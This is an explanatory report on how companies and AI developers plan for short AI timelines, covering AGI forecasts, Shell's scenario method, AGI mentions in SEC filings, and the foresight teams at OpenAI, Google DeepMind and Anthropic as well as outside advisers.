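# How companies plan for short AI timelines: foresight teams inside and outside the firm

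## What short AI timelines are and why companies plan for them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A timeline is short if it predicts human-level AI within roughly five years. Some companies now ask how this would affect them, including how much office space they would still need, whom they would still train, and which investments would still be profitable. These questions are handled by a foresight team, which works out what possible futures would mean for an organisation's present decisions.

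The level of ability forecasters most often name is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across the full range of cognitive work. Definitions differ, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% on the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI was already here, but Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, cites some recent research papers that conclude it is not. A date for AGI is therefore of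 little use unless the forecaster defines the term.

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a dated, checkable statement with a probability attached. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans rather than to predict what will happen. For a couple planning an outdoor wedding, "There is a 30% chance of rain on Saturday afternoon" is a forecast, which they can check by Sunday. "It starts to rain at two, the lawn turns to mud and 120 guests need somewhere to eat" is a scenario. Nobody can mark it right or wrong, but it is useful if it prompts the couple to call about a marquee, which might be sensible whether the chance of rain is 30% or 10%.

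### The range of forecasts in late 2026

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. His estimate shortened during 2026. He spoke in April of a very good chance of AGI within five years, and in June of three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*.

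Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which includes exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. The Decoder describes this scale in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* and reports that Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. The two DeepMind founders' forecasts are further apart than the headlines suggest, because Hassabis's AGI resembles Legg's full AGI. Legg's spacing would put full AGI at around 2031 to 2034, while Hassabis's window closes in late 2029.

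Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond the best humans, was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He bases the second forecast on the first, arguing that once AI can do AI research, it will compress many years of progress into one. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, and because of evidence that AI already speeds up work at the leading laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimates a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough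 to overthrow a government arrives within a year if nobody slows down.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50%. Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

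Other sceptics argue from their experience at work. One reader told Patel that he could not have a real job in which he used AI every day, because the reader had such a job and saw nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agrees. He calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, and he has long argued that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their productivity. His short timeline is about where AI research is heading, so an insurer could accept it and still not know when software will process its customers' claims.

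In the largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the forecasts depended heavily on what was asked. The median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires that somebody put the machines to work, it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The survey is now three years old, and much of the shift towards earlier dates has happened since. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A company also cannot simply follow whoever has been right before, because too few forecasts in the field have been settled to show who is reliable.

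### Why the spread is a problem for long commitments

A forecaster can hold a wide range of dates in mind. A company has to sign the lease or not sign it.

Suppose a hypothetical firm needs 400 desks from the start of 2027. It can sign a ten-year lease at $1 million a year, or pay $1.2 million a year for three years, with the right to renew at the same price per desk for as many desks as it then wants. If its needs don't change, the long lease costs $10 million over the decade and the flexible one costs $12 million. If AI halves the number of desks it needs from 2030 on, the long lease still costs $10 million, but the flexible one costs $7.8 million (three years at $1.2 million and seven at $0.6 million). The flexible lease has the lower expected cost if the firm puts the chance of that halving above about 48%.

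Legg's 50% falls just above that line and Erdil's 20% well below it. Legg's figure is about what an AI system will be able to do, and Erdil's is about AI that surpasses every human expert, but the lease depends on how many people the firm will employ in 2030. That depends on its customers, its regulators and how quickly it adopts new tools, as well as on the technology. The firm therefore has to plan around the experts' disagreement and also convert their forecasts into an estimate of how many desks it will need.

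Training raises the same difficulty and is harder to undo, because a company cannot recover what it has spent on a half-trained actuary. A three-year training scheme that starts in 2027 and takes another five years to pay for itself breaks even in 2035, well after Hassabis's date but well before Erdil's.

Firms have been slow to take this up. In mid-2024 Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that organisations often plan a decade or more ahead, yet very few seriously allowed for continued improvement in AI. He partly blamed talk of superintelligence, which he said gives neither believers nor doubters anything to plan for, since nobody can plan for "a machine god". He proposed that organisations prepare for four futures at once: a plateau in what AI can do, steady growth, exponential growth, and AGI. Sarma and colleagues give similar advice,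 mainly to governments, and point out that defence planners prepare for war without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Companies learned this kind of planning largely from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. The best-known account is a pair of *Harvard Business Review* articles by Pierre Wack, who ran the group's business environment division from 1971 to 1981. Since 1965, Shell had used a planning system that looked six years ahead, the first year in detail and the other five in outline. Wack (1985) explains in *Scenarios* that its designers had unconsciously built it for a world of "more of the same". Oil projects take longer than six years to pay off, so Shell commissioned studies of the year 2000 and asked a dozen of its largest businesses to look fifteen years ahead. Both efforts produced the same forecast, that spare oil capacity was about to disappear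 and Middle Eastern producers would gain control of the market.

Shell's first scenarios were no help. At its French company, Wack's team combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, into four futures. A later set for the whole group was just as tidy, and top managers could do nothing with it. Wack decided that the planners had to separate what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, anyone can say that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days after that. The planners looked for similar certainty in oil. They compared each exporting country's reserves with its capacity to spend the revenue and found none that was ample in both, so no government had both the oil to meet the expected demand and a good reason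 to pump it.

In September 1972 Shell's planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the first family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975. In the second, supply stayed sufficient, and the planners spelled out what that would take; one version needed three separate miracles. The scenarios won the directors' attention, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack later admitted that six scenarios were far too many. His second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), begins with him telling a well-known futurist that another set of six was "impenetrable".

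In the 1973 scenarios, the planners treated the disruption as certain and only its date as uncertain. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which they regarded as illusions, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. They chose five years because a new oil facility typically took that long to bring into service, and fifteen because it took that long to pay off. The phantoms let Wack's team measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that did not come. The lease calculation above does the same on a small scale. The oil embargo came in October 1973, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios.

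Wack was describing his own work, and others tell the story differently. Harvard Business Review (2013) gives his colleague Edward Newland equal credit for defining the practice and says that Shell brought Wack in to get senior executives' attention. The historical study *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), which draws on the company's scenario archives, finds much exaggeration in the management literature that followed his articles. It also presents the scenarios as a way Shell tried to convince governments and the public that large oil companies still had a proper role. The episode is therefore weak evidence that scenarios make a company money. Wack himself, in a passage quoted in Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019), valued scenarios more for discovering new options than for anticipating risk.

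Planners who apply Shell's method to AI also start from a weaker position than Shell's planners did. Wack's team could count reserves and budgets, and by 1973 they were sure what would happen and unsure only of the year, whereas serious people still disagree about what the arrival of AGI would mean.

### AGI in company filings

Nobody knows how many companies plan for AGI, because hardly any publish such plans. Companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offer some public evidence. For *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), the investment-advice company The Motley Fool searched filings from January 2023 to 14 October 2026 for "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and two variants of "superintelligence". It counted a mention only if the company was discussing its own risks, products, strategy,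 spending, investments or contracts.

The search found 29 companies, 21 of which began after June 2025. Seven of the 29 belong to the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100, the indices that cover most of the largest US-listed firms. By comparison, 437 of the 515 companies in those indices cited ordinary AI in annual reports filed in 2026. Only Meta used AGI language in an annual report.

That last detail affects how much readers can conclude from the count. Companies must list the risks they consider material in their annual reports, and Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) found that AI mentions in those reports increasingly appear among the risk factors. Companies announce news on a different form, the 8-K, often by attaching a press release. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined more than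 7,800 8-K filings about AI and judged around two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive. AGI has so far appeared almost entirely outside annual reports, and 14 companies present it as an opportunity while six present it as a risk. In an earnings release that Meta submitted to the SEC, Mark Zuckerberg said he was excited to build "personal superintelligence for everyone in the world."

Each of these mentions shows that a company was willing to use the word "AGI" in a document for which it is legally answerable, and the rise since mid-2025 shows that more companies are willing. The mentions do not show that anyone wrote a scenario or changed a hiring plan, so the Motley Fool is generous in calling them a first look at how companies are formally planning for AGI. Companies missing from the count may also be planning. Many private companies file nothing with the SEC, and a bank that was quietly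 working out how many analysts to recruit in 2029 might call the subject "automation".

Meta and the bank represent two kinds of firm that plan very differently. AI developers such as Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI see results before the public does, and their decisions help determine when new systems arrive. They also publish some of their thinking. In September 2026, for example, Google DeepMind opened an institute to study what comes after AGI, from safety to giving everyone a stake in the growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Companies that only use AI, such as the bank, know their own work far better than any laboratory does, but they can't see unreleased models or influence when they arrive. They also have little reason to tell competitors what they expect, so most of the public evidence about foresight teams comes from the developers.

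## The internal team: its task, place in the company and staff

A foresight team can consist of two people, and most of its design follows from the question the company gives it. For a bank or an insurer, "Which of our plans would we regret if AI could do most office work by 2030?" is a better question than "When will AGI arrive?" The staff know the company's plans and can answer the first question without agreeing on a date, but they have no better way of settling the second than the experts who already disagree about it.

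### Three roles for a foresight team

René Rohrbeck and Hans Georg Gemünden, two management researchers, distinguished three roles for such teams in *Corporate Foresight* (2011), which drew on 19 case studies and 107 interviews. The strategist explores new fields of business. The initiator increases the number of ideas the company considers. The opponent challenges existing projects to improve their results. Rohrbeck and Gemünden studied innovation, not AGI, but their roles also apply to planning for AGI because each calls for a different team.

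A hypothetical insurer employs 2,000 people to process claims and is about to spend $60 million on a new claims centre, which would open in 2028 and pay for itself by 2036.

A strategist would ask which kinds of insurance the company should enter or leave if software could settle most claims. The strategist would need profit figures for each product and direct access to the chief executive, since few other people can close a division. An initiator would look for new products, such as cover for damage done by a customer's AI agents, and would work best beside the underwriters, who could price a trial version within weeks. An opponent would challenge the proposed claims centre by asking how many claims people would still be handling in 2032. The opponent would have to see the proposal before the board approved it, and could not report to the executive who had proposed it.

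One team can take on more than one role, but the roles conflict. As initiator, the team depends on the goodwill of the product departments, which it uses up when it acts as opponent. A company worried about short timelines probably needs the opponent role first, because the plans most exposed to an early AGI are the long commitments the company is already preparing to make.

### Reporting line, staff and access

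Who the team reports to largely determines who reads its work. A team that reports to a chief strategy officer can get its findings into the annual plan. If the same team reports to the head of public affairs, it will probably end up writing speeches and policy papers.

Most companies have few people to spare. *The Corporate Strategy Function in an AI-First World* (Pidun, Gjerstad and colleagues, 2026), an article from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), draws on a database of more than 400 companies. On average, 58% of a company's strategy staff work centrally and the rest in its business units. The median strategy team has 11 full-time employees, so three full-time futurists would take up more than a quarter of it. A part-time group that borrows its members from other departments is more realistic for most firms. At least one member should be able to read an AI paper critically. The others should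 know how the company spends its money and whom it is about to hire, because a machine-learning expert won't know, for example, how long an insurer takes to train a claims handler.

The team also needs access to confidential documents. A company that only uses AI has no unreleased models to show the team, but it can share its lease terms, its product margins and the ages of its workers. A leak could harm the company. If a draft list of jobs that might disappear by 2030 got out, it would frighten the people in those jobs, and those with the best prospects elsewhere would leave first.

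The team should tailor its work to the people who have to act on it. An essay on the future of work would be much less useful to the insurer's board than two pages that set out the assumptions about 2030 behind the $60 million and describe a smaller claims centre that the company could extend later.

Someone then has to respond, so the insurer could give the executive in charge of the centre thirty days to change the proposal or explain in writing why not. Shell's planners found in 1972 that interest from top managers was not enough to get a response.

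### OpenAI's succession of teams

OpenAI has left the fullest public record of a company trying out these choices. Since 2024 it has closed two teams that dealt with the arrival of AGI, appointed a chief futurist who left within months, and started a third team.

The first of them, AGI Readiness, had the task closest to a foresight team's. Fortune (2024) described its leader, Miles Brundage, as responsible for thinking about policies that would help both the company and society prepare for AGI. In October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving after more than six years to continue his work with fewer constraints. OpenAI closed the team and split its members among other teams, while the economic researchers, who had been part of AGI Readiness until shortly before, went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. A policy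 researcher who had worked closely with Brundage later left too, and told colleagues that the mission was easier to pursue from outside now that the team was gone.

By then OpenAI had another team with a broad brief, called Mission Alignment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had announced it on 25 September 2024, about a month before AGI Readiness closed, and had put the safety researcher Joshua Achiam in charge. Its task was to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is a much vaguer assignment than preparing a company for AGI, and it is hard to say what a finding would look like or which executive would have to respond to one. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had dissolved the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

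Achiam then became chief futurist. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he explained that his aim was to study how the world would change in response to AI and AGI. He had one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had spent his career in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community. The two planned to publish articles and research, and to talk to experts through the OpenAI Forum, the company's discussion programme for outsiders.

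Their early work was for governments. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior national security leaders to examine how AI might affect deterrence, the resources behind national power and states' ability to adapt. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, drew a lesson from it that would apply equally to companies. She wrote that the countries that do best may be the ones that understand the range of possibilities early enough to act, even if others predict the future more precisely.

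One of Achiam's themes, test-time compute, did bear on OpenAI's own business. Test-time compute is the processing a model does while it works on an answer, and more of it tends to produce a better answer. Achiam expected this to have surprising effects on competition between companies and on where capital goes. For a company that has to order computing capacity years ahead, this means demand depends on both the number of customers and the difficulty of their problems. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone used Achiam's work to decide how much capacity to buy.

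Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026, after nearly nine years at the company and about five months as chief futurist. At the time, OpenAI had not named a replacement or said publicly whether it would keep the post, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

That same month, on 6 July, Dean Ball joined to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Ball had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy as an adviser in the White House science office, and was known as a critic of both the industry and the government. He announced the job in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, where he wrote that the team reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. OpenAI's careers site lists the team under Global Affairs, which deals with governments, but its job advertisement for the team includes Global Affairs among the departments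 with which the team must coordinate.

Ball's announcement also listed the team's subjects: catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that design their own successors), the effect of AI on jobs, and the relationship between AI laboratories, governments and society. The team would draft proposals for legislation and work on how OpenAI governs itself. Kwon told Axios that he looked forward to having Ball "pressure-test and shape our thinking" (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). He added that he expected and welcomed disagreement, but he is also the officer responsible for strategy, so pressure-testing would require the team to oppose its own boss on some questions.

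By August the team had settled on a different kind of question. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the opening post of the team's blog, Ball (2026) asks how free society should change so that people keep their rights and agency once transformative AI arrives. His main worry is concentrated power. He argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that automation may remove that need. The question is important, but answering it would not help OpenAI make business decisions such as how many salespeople to hire. The post discusses business at one point, where Ball expects AI to change the structure of firms as deeply as the railroads did when they gave rise to the modern managerial corporation. He says the team will have to do a lot of forecasting to work out how.

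OpenAI's *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, a job advertisement offering $250,000 to $280,000 plus equity, similarly describes the team as an "internal think tank" focused on research and writing. The team draws on law, economics, political science, history and institutional design, among other fields. Ball wanted a "heterodox" mix and did not insist on expertise in machine learning or AI policy. This mix suits a question about free society, though a team that planned OpenAI's own investments would want somebody from finance.

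The advertisement contains the best public evidence that Strategic Futures also advises the company. The person hired will prepare briefings and decision documents for executives, keep records of decisions and risks, and make sure people do what they agreed to in meetings. Ball wanted close contact with the technical staff to learn how AI was developing and what risks were emerging. All this gives the team a way to reach decision-makers, but OpenAI has not disclosed what the briefings recommend or whether any executive has to reply to them.

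The Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half, and the chief futurist's post was filled for less than half a year. At that rate of turnover, a team that made a forecast for 2030 would be gone long before anyone could check it, and the next team would have little reason to look up what the forecast got wrong.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind has divided similar work among several groups. In April 2025 it was recruiting a researcher for "post-AGI" questions, which ranged from economics, law and education to machine consciousness. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* reported the sceptical view that talk of AGI's enormous effects is useful marketing and distracts people from the harm that AI systems already do. One job advertisement isn't enough to tell whether that is right, but the company kept recruiting, which would be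 a slow and expensive way to get publicity. DeepMind's *Research Scientist* (2025), a post advertised that December, required a doctorate in one of nine subjects, including philosophy, law and psychology.

A third advertisement, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* (2026), was more technical. The new researcher would look for paths that AI development might take after AGI and the obstacles along them. The team's key questions included how to test systems that are better than people and how to forecast AI progress quantitatively. Google's planners could use such forecasts to decide how many data centres to build, but it is not publicly known whether they receive them.

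Google DeepMind also has a group for the economics of AGI. In May 2026 the company announced that it had hired the economist Alex Imas as the group's director, according to Blockchain.News' *Google DeepMind Hires AGI Economics Director* (2026). The group published its first project, *The Economics of Intelligence*, in October. In it, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask when better AI will transform the economy, which looks almost unchanged even though AI agents have improved exponentially. Part of their explanation is that people have been measuring single agents, while the economy consists of competing organisations. Agents therefore need to work together as well as be competent at individual skills such as coding, but most benchmarks do not yet track how well they work together.

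The argument implies that firms could grow far larger than any today if AI agents coordinate well enough. Economists since Ronald Coase have held that a firm stops growing when organising another task inside the firm costs more than buying it on the market, and such agents could remove this limit. Imas recommends watching how well agents coordinate, and expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. The argument is theoretical and written for the public, but an ordinary employer could still use it. If Imas is right, a bank that waits for mass layoffs among its competitors before it takes AI seriously will miss the earlier change in wages.

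The DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026, is a publisher. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that it aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public. Its directors are senior: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, who is also managing editor, and James Manyika, whom Constantin identifies as Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. But the institute tells readers to treat its essays as conversation starters, not as Google's official view. In one essay, *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for managing economic disruption, partly by asking whether each would hold up across different scenarios. A company could test its investments the same way, but these policies are for whole societies.

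Advice on Google's own plans seems to come from individuals. In the summer of 2026 Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the two would work closely on "strategic and global AGI matters". Google DeepMind also has a chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, a former Yale professor and chief scientist of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates (CRN, *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*). Pichai could ignore either of them, but a co-founder who chairs the laboratory is much harder to reassign than a seven-person team. The weakness is that Hassabis, who told employees that AGI felt close at hand, has by his own account worked towards it his whole life. If he is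 also the main adviser on when it will come, somebody else has to challenge his forecasts.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a body called The Anthropic Institute. In *When AI builds itself*, the institute uses public benchmarks and previously unreported company data to show that AI is already speeding up AI development. Anthropic is handing a growing share of that work to AI systems, and the institute warns that fully autonomous self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, though it does not regard it as inevitable. The paper gives other companies' planners data they cannot collect themselves, but it leaves open what Anthropic has changed in its own hiring or spending as a result.

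All these companies have teams that mainly write for the public, and some of the same people may also advise on the company's plans. AGI Readiness was designed to do both. Strategic Futures has both tasks on paper, but its public work is far easier to see. This pattern may be misleading, because outsiders can read a team's essays but would not see it advise the finance director to delay a data centre. The AI developers may have effective private planning groups that nobody outside has heard of.

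### What other companies have disclosed

Few companies outside the AI industry appear to have teams dedicated to AI timelines. At least, they rarely disclose such teams, even when they mention AGI in their securities filings.

BCG's benchmark suggests that strategy teams do the planning instead. In 40% of the companies, the strategy team acts mainly as a portfolio manager, helping to decide which businesses to own and fund. In another 30% it serves as an office for the chief executive. The remaining teams coordinate strategy work across the company or provide it as an internal service. Most of this work follows the annual planning cycle, as Pidun and colleagues point out, which leaves no natural place for a question that falls due in 2031.

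Some ordinary companies use AI to look ahead. Pidun and colleagues give the example of L'Oréal, whose TrendSpotter tool analyses data from more than 3,500 online sources to predict beauty trends six to eighteen months in advance. The drug company Sanofi has a tool that lets more than 15,000 employees run strategic analyses and what-if scenarios. Shell still has a scenarios team, which runs large models of the global energy system to support long-term decisions. Using AI or computer modelling to forecast is different from forecasting what AI itself will do to the business, although an existing scenarios team could clearly take up that question.

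Banks review the risks of the AI systems they already use, partly because their supervisors expect it. The reviewers ask what happens if a program approves the wrong loan or misses a fraud, and they set controls according to the damage it could do. By that standard, a simple program that can move money may need tighter limits than an advanced model that only drafts memos. These reviews don't cover how many analysts the bank should recruit in 2029, but a foresight team could copy the way banks make the opponent's role mandatory. When a bank's staff develop a model to calculate credit risk, people who had no part in building it must check its assumptions and can object to its use.

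Insurers could also plan for AGI through a process they already have. Large insurers in the European Union and the United States must regularly assess whether their capital would cover the risks in their business plans, which includes considering hypothetical bad years. They could add a scenario in which AI halves the demand for some kinds of commercial insurance. Public examples of insurers doing this for AGI are hard to find.

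Private equity firms have perhaps the strongest reason to ask about AI timelines. They typically sell the companies they buy after several years, so the sale price depends on what the next buyer expects in the years after that. A firm that buys a call-centre operator in 2027 and hopes to sell it in 2032 needs a buyer who expects people to still be answering calls in 2037. The investment committee, which approves each purchase, would be the natural place for someone to argue against a deal. But the committee reviews one purchase at a time, so it could miss that a dozen companies in the portfolio depend on the same assumption.

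Many software companies charge for each person who uses their product, so their revenue falls if customers employ fewer people, even when the software is as useful as ever. A strategist would ask whether to charge for completed work instead, and how quickly to switch. The company would not want competitors to know the answer, which is one reason outsiders can't tell whether a company has no foresight team or has told its team to keep quiet.

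### The independence problem

One objection to internal foresight teams is that a company can ignore or close them, and employees have limited means of resisting. The usual evidence is OpenAI's history, which shows that closure can happen. The reasons are much less clear, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI closed a team because of something the team had found.

Achiam's departure shows how hard such events are to interpret. The chief futurist, the head of ethics and the head of safety systems all left in the same period, which looks like a retreat from long-term thinking. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left in the same wave, as the company rebuilt its leadership ahead of an expected stock market listing. One of Axios' sources called the departures a long-overdue removal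 of underperforming leaders, while Greg Brockman, a co-founder, described them as a change of corporate focus. Neither account is independent, and neither singles out the futurist.

It can be unclear whether a company has closed a team. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that specialists in cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) notes that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but disagree about what to call this arrangement.

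Specialists dispersed in this way may gain influence. An economist who works for the chief economist, for example, may have more than one in a small futures team. But nobody is then responsible for considering the effects of AI on the company as a whole. If AI advances faster than expected, it will affect recruitment, office space and investment at the same time, and a company with one specialist in each department may find that each of them assumed the others' plans would stay the same.

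The best reply to the objection is that outsiders can't see the plans. Ball made a version of this argument when he took the job. He thinks AI laboratories will shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about how to govern AI, and he found that his ideas about those decisions stayed "hopelessly abstract" while he was outside. He concluded that he had to "go inside", but added that others can do good policy work elsewhere. Brundage had made the opposite move two years earlier, and both men may have been right, since Brundage wanted to publish with fewer constraints and Ball wanted to see how a laboratory works and influence what it does.

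Ball's argument is stronger for a team that advises on a company's own plans. Outside advisers can challenge a company's view of AI, but they can object to a proposed claims centre only if someone shows them the proposal. Insiders can read it before the board does. However, access does not guarantee influence, even for a team with as much access as Shell's planners had.

Ball negotiated terms to protect his independence. Nobody at OpenAI may approve or edit what he writes in his newsletter, on his X account or in his forthcoming book, and he says in Hyperdimensional that he would not have taken the job without this. The protection does not cover the team's official publications, which go through internal review and approval that the new program manager will coordinate. Ball also accepts that he may not be free to write about lawsuits, future products or other confidential plans. These exceptions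 are sensible for an employee, but an opponent inside the company has to challenge those confidential plans. If Ball thinks that OpenAI is about to build too many data centres, he can tell Kwon, but he may not be free to publish his objection.

An internal opponent therefore needs protection inside the company. Internal auditors have had the same difficulty for decades because they inspect the work of the executives who pay them, so many companies have the chief auditor report to a committee of the board. The hypothetical insurer's board could likewise appoint the opponent for three years, so that one bad budget does not end the job, and refuse to vote on any commitment longer than five years until the sponsor has answered the opponent in writing. The directors could still build the claims centre. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have not disclosed terms of this kind for the people who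 study their futures.

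## Outside teams and advisers

An outside adviser can tell a company that its plan is wrong without risking a job, but knows only what the company shares. Companies can get help with AI timelines from five kinds of outsider. The usual arrangements are roughly as follows, though contracts vary.

| Outsider | What the company hands over | What it gets back | What the outsider can't see | The outsider's interest |
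|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | A question, a fee and sometimes data | A study, often public | Plans and results the company withholds | Later commissions, continued access |
| Forecasting group | Precisely worded questions and a fee | Probabilities with reasons | The company's costs, contracts and politics | Repeat business, a good accuracy record |
| Consultancy | Accounts, plans and staff time | Private recommendations | Unreleased AI models, in most cases | Follow-on work |
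| Advisory council | Briefings and draft research | Criticism and ideas | Most day-to-day decisions | Prestige, access to data |
| Industry consortium | Staff time and some data | Shared reports and tools | Other members' private plans | Whatever the members sell |

### Research institutes and forecasting groups

Google DeepMind commissioned a study of AI progress from the research institute Epoch AI, which published it in September 2025 and summarised the findings in *What will AI look like in 2030?* The researchers extended past trends to 2030, then looked for reasons the trends might not continue, such as a shortage of data, electricity or money. They found most of these reasons unconvincing, and expected the computers that train a leading model to cost more than $100 billion by 2030.

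Company planners can use Epoch AI's forecasts to separate what AI can do from when it will change their business. Epoch AI expects software engineering to change dramatically by 2030. But it expects few if any of the drugs approved by then to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025, because laboratory experiments and clinical trials take so long. A drug company that accepted both forecasts would reorganise its early research first and change its sales projections years later.

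Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* names Google DeepMind as its sponsor on the title page of the full report, where the authors also take responsibility for the conclusions. They collected benchmark scores from public leaderboards and from the documents that developers release with their models. DeepMind's planners therefore got a view of the field from people who had to rely on public results, and could compare it with what they knew privately.

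Epoch AI's forecast was too cautious, at least in mathematics, though a reader might suspect a forecast sponsored by an AI developer of being optimistic. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 AI would help mathematicians turn sketches of proofs into formal ones. AI had passed that level by the autumn of 2026, and its progress in mathematics helped change Patel's mind about timelines.

A forecasting group answers narrower questions. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. It sells subscriptions to forecasts of general interest, custom forecasts for individual clients, and training, according to its *Forecasting Services*. *Superforecasting in a nutshell* reports that its competitor Hypermind has corporate clients and some forecasters with records going back almost two decades. The much smaller AI Futures Project, which has at most ten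 employees, also developed a tabletop exercise about the arrival of AGI, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI Futures Project*.

Companies rarely disclose what they ask such groups about AI, so the best-documented commission comes from a foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for superforecasters to review a report by one of its analysts, Joe Carlsmith, on whether power-seeking AI could threaten humanity's existence. The superforecasters had to give probabilities for the same series of questions Carlsmith had answered, and to forecast when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause human extinction or permanently limit humanity's potential. Their review came out in October 2023.

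A company could copy this design. The hypothetical insurer's foresight team might write down the probability that software will settle half of the company's motor claims without human help by the end of 2030, then pay superforecasters to answer the same question. If the answers differed widely, the team would know which assumption to examine first. The superforecasters would not know, for example, that half the insurer's old claims files are scanned handwriting. They have a good reason to be honest because they have an accuracy record to protect, but this question would not be settled until years after the insurer had paid them.

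### Advisory councils and consortia

A standing council costs little and can comment on a company's work for years. Anthropic announced its Economic Advisory Council in April 2025 with eight economists and added two more in May (Anthropic, 2025). Members include Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, John List of the University of Chicago, Silvana Tenreyro, a former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, and Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who studies how automation affects wages and jobs. The council's task is to advise the company on AI's effects on labour markets, growth and society, and to help set the research agenda for the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI at work.

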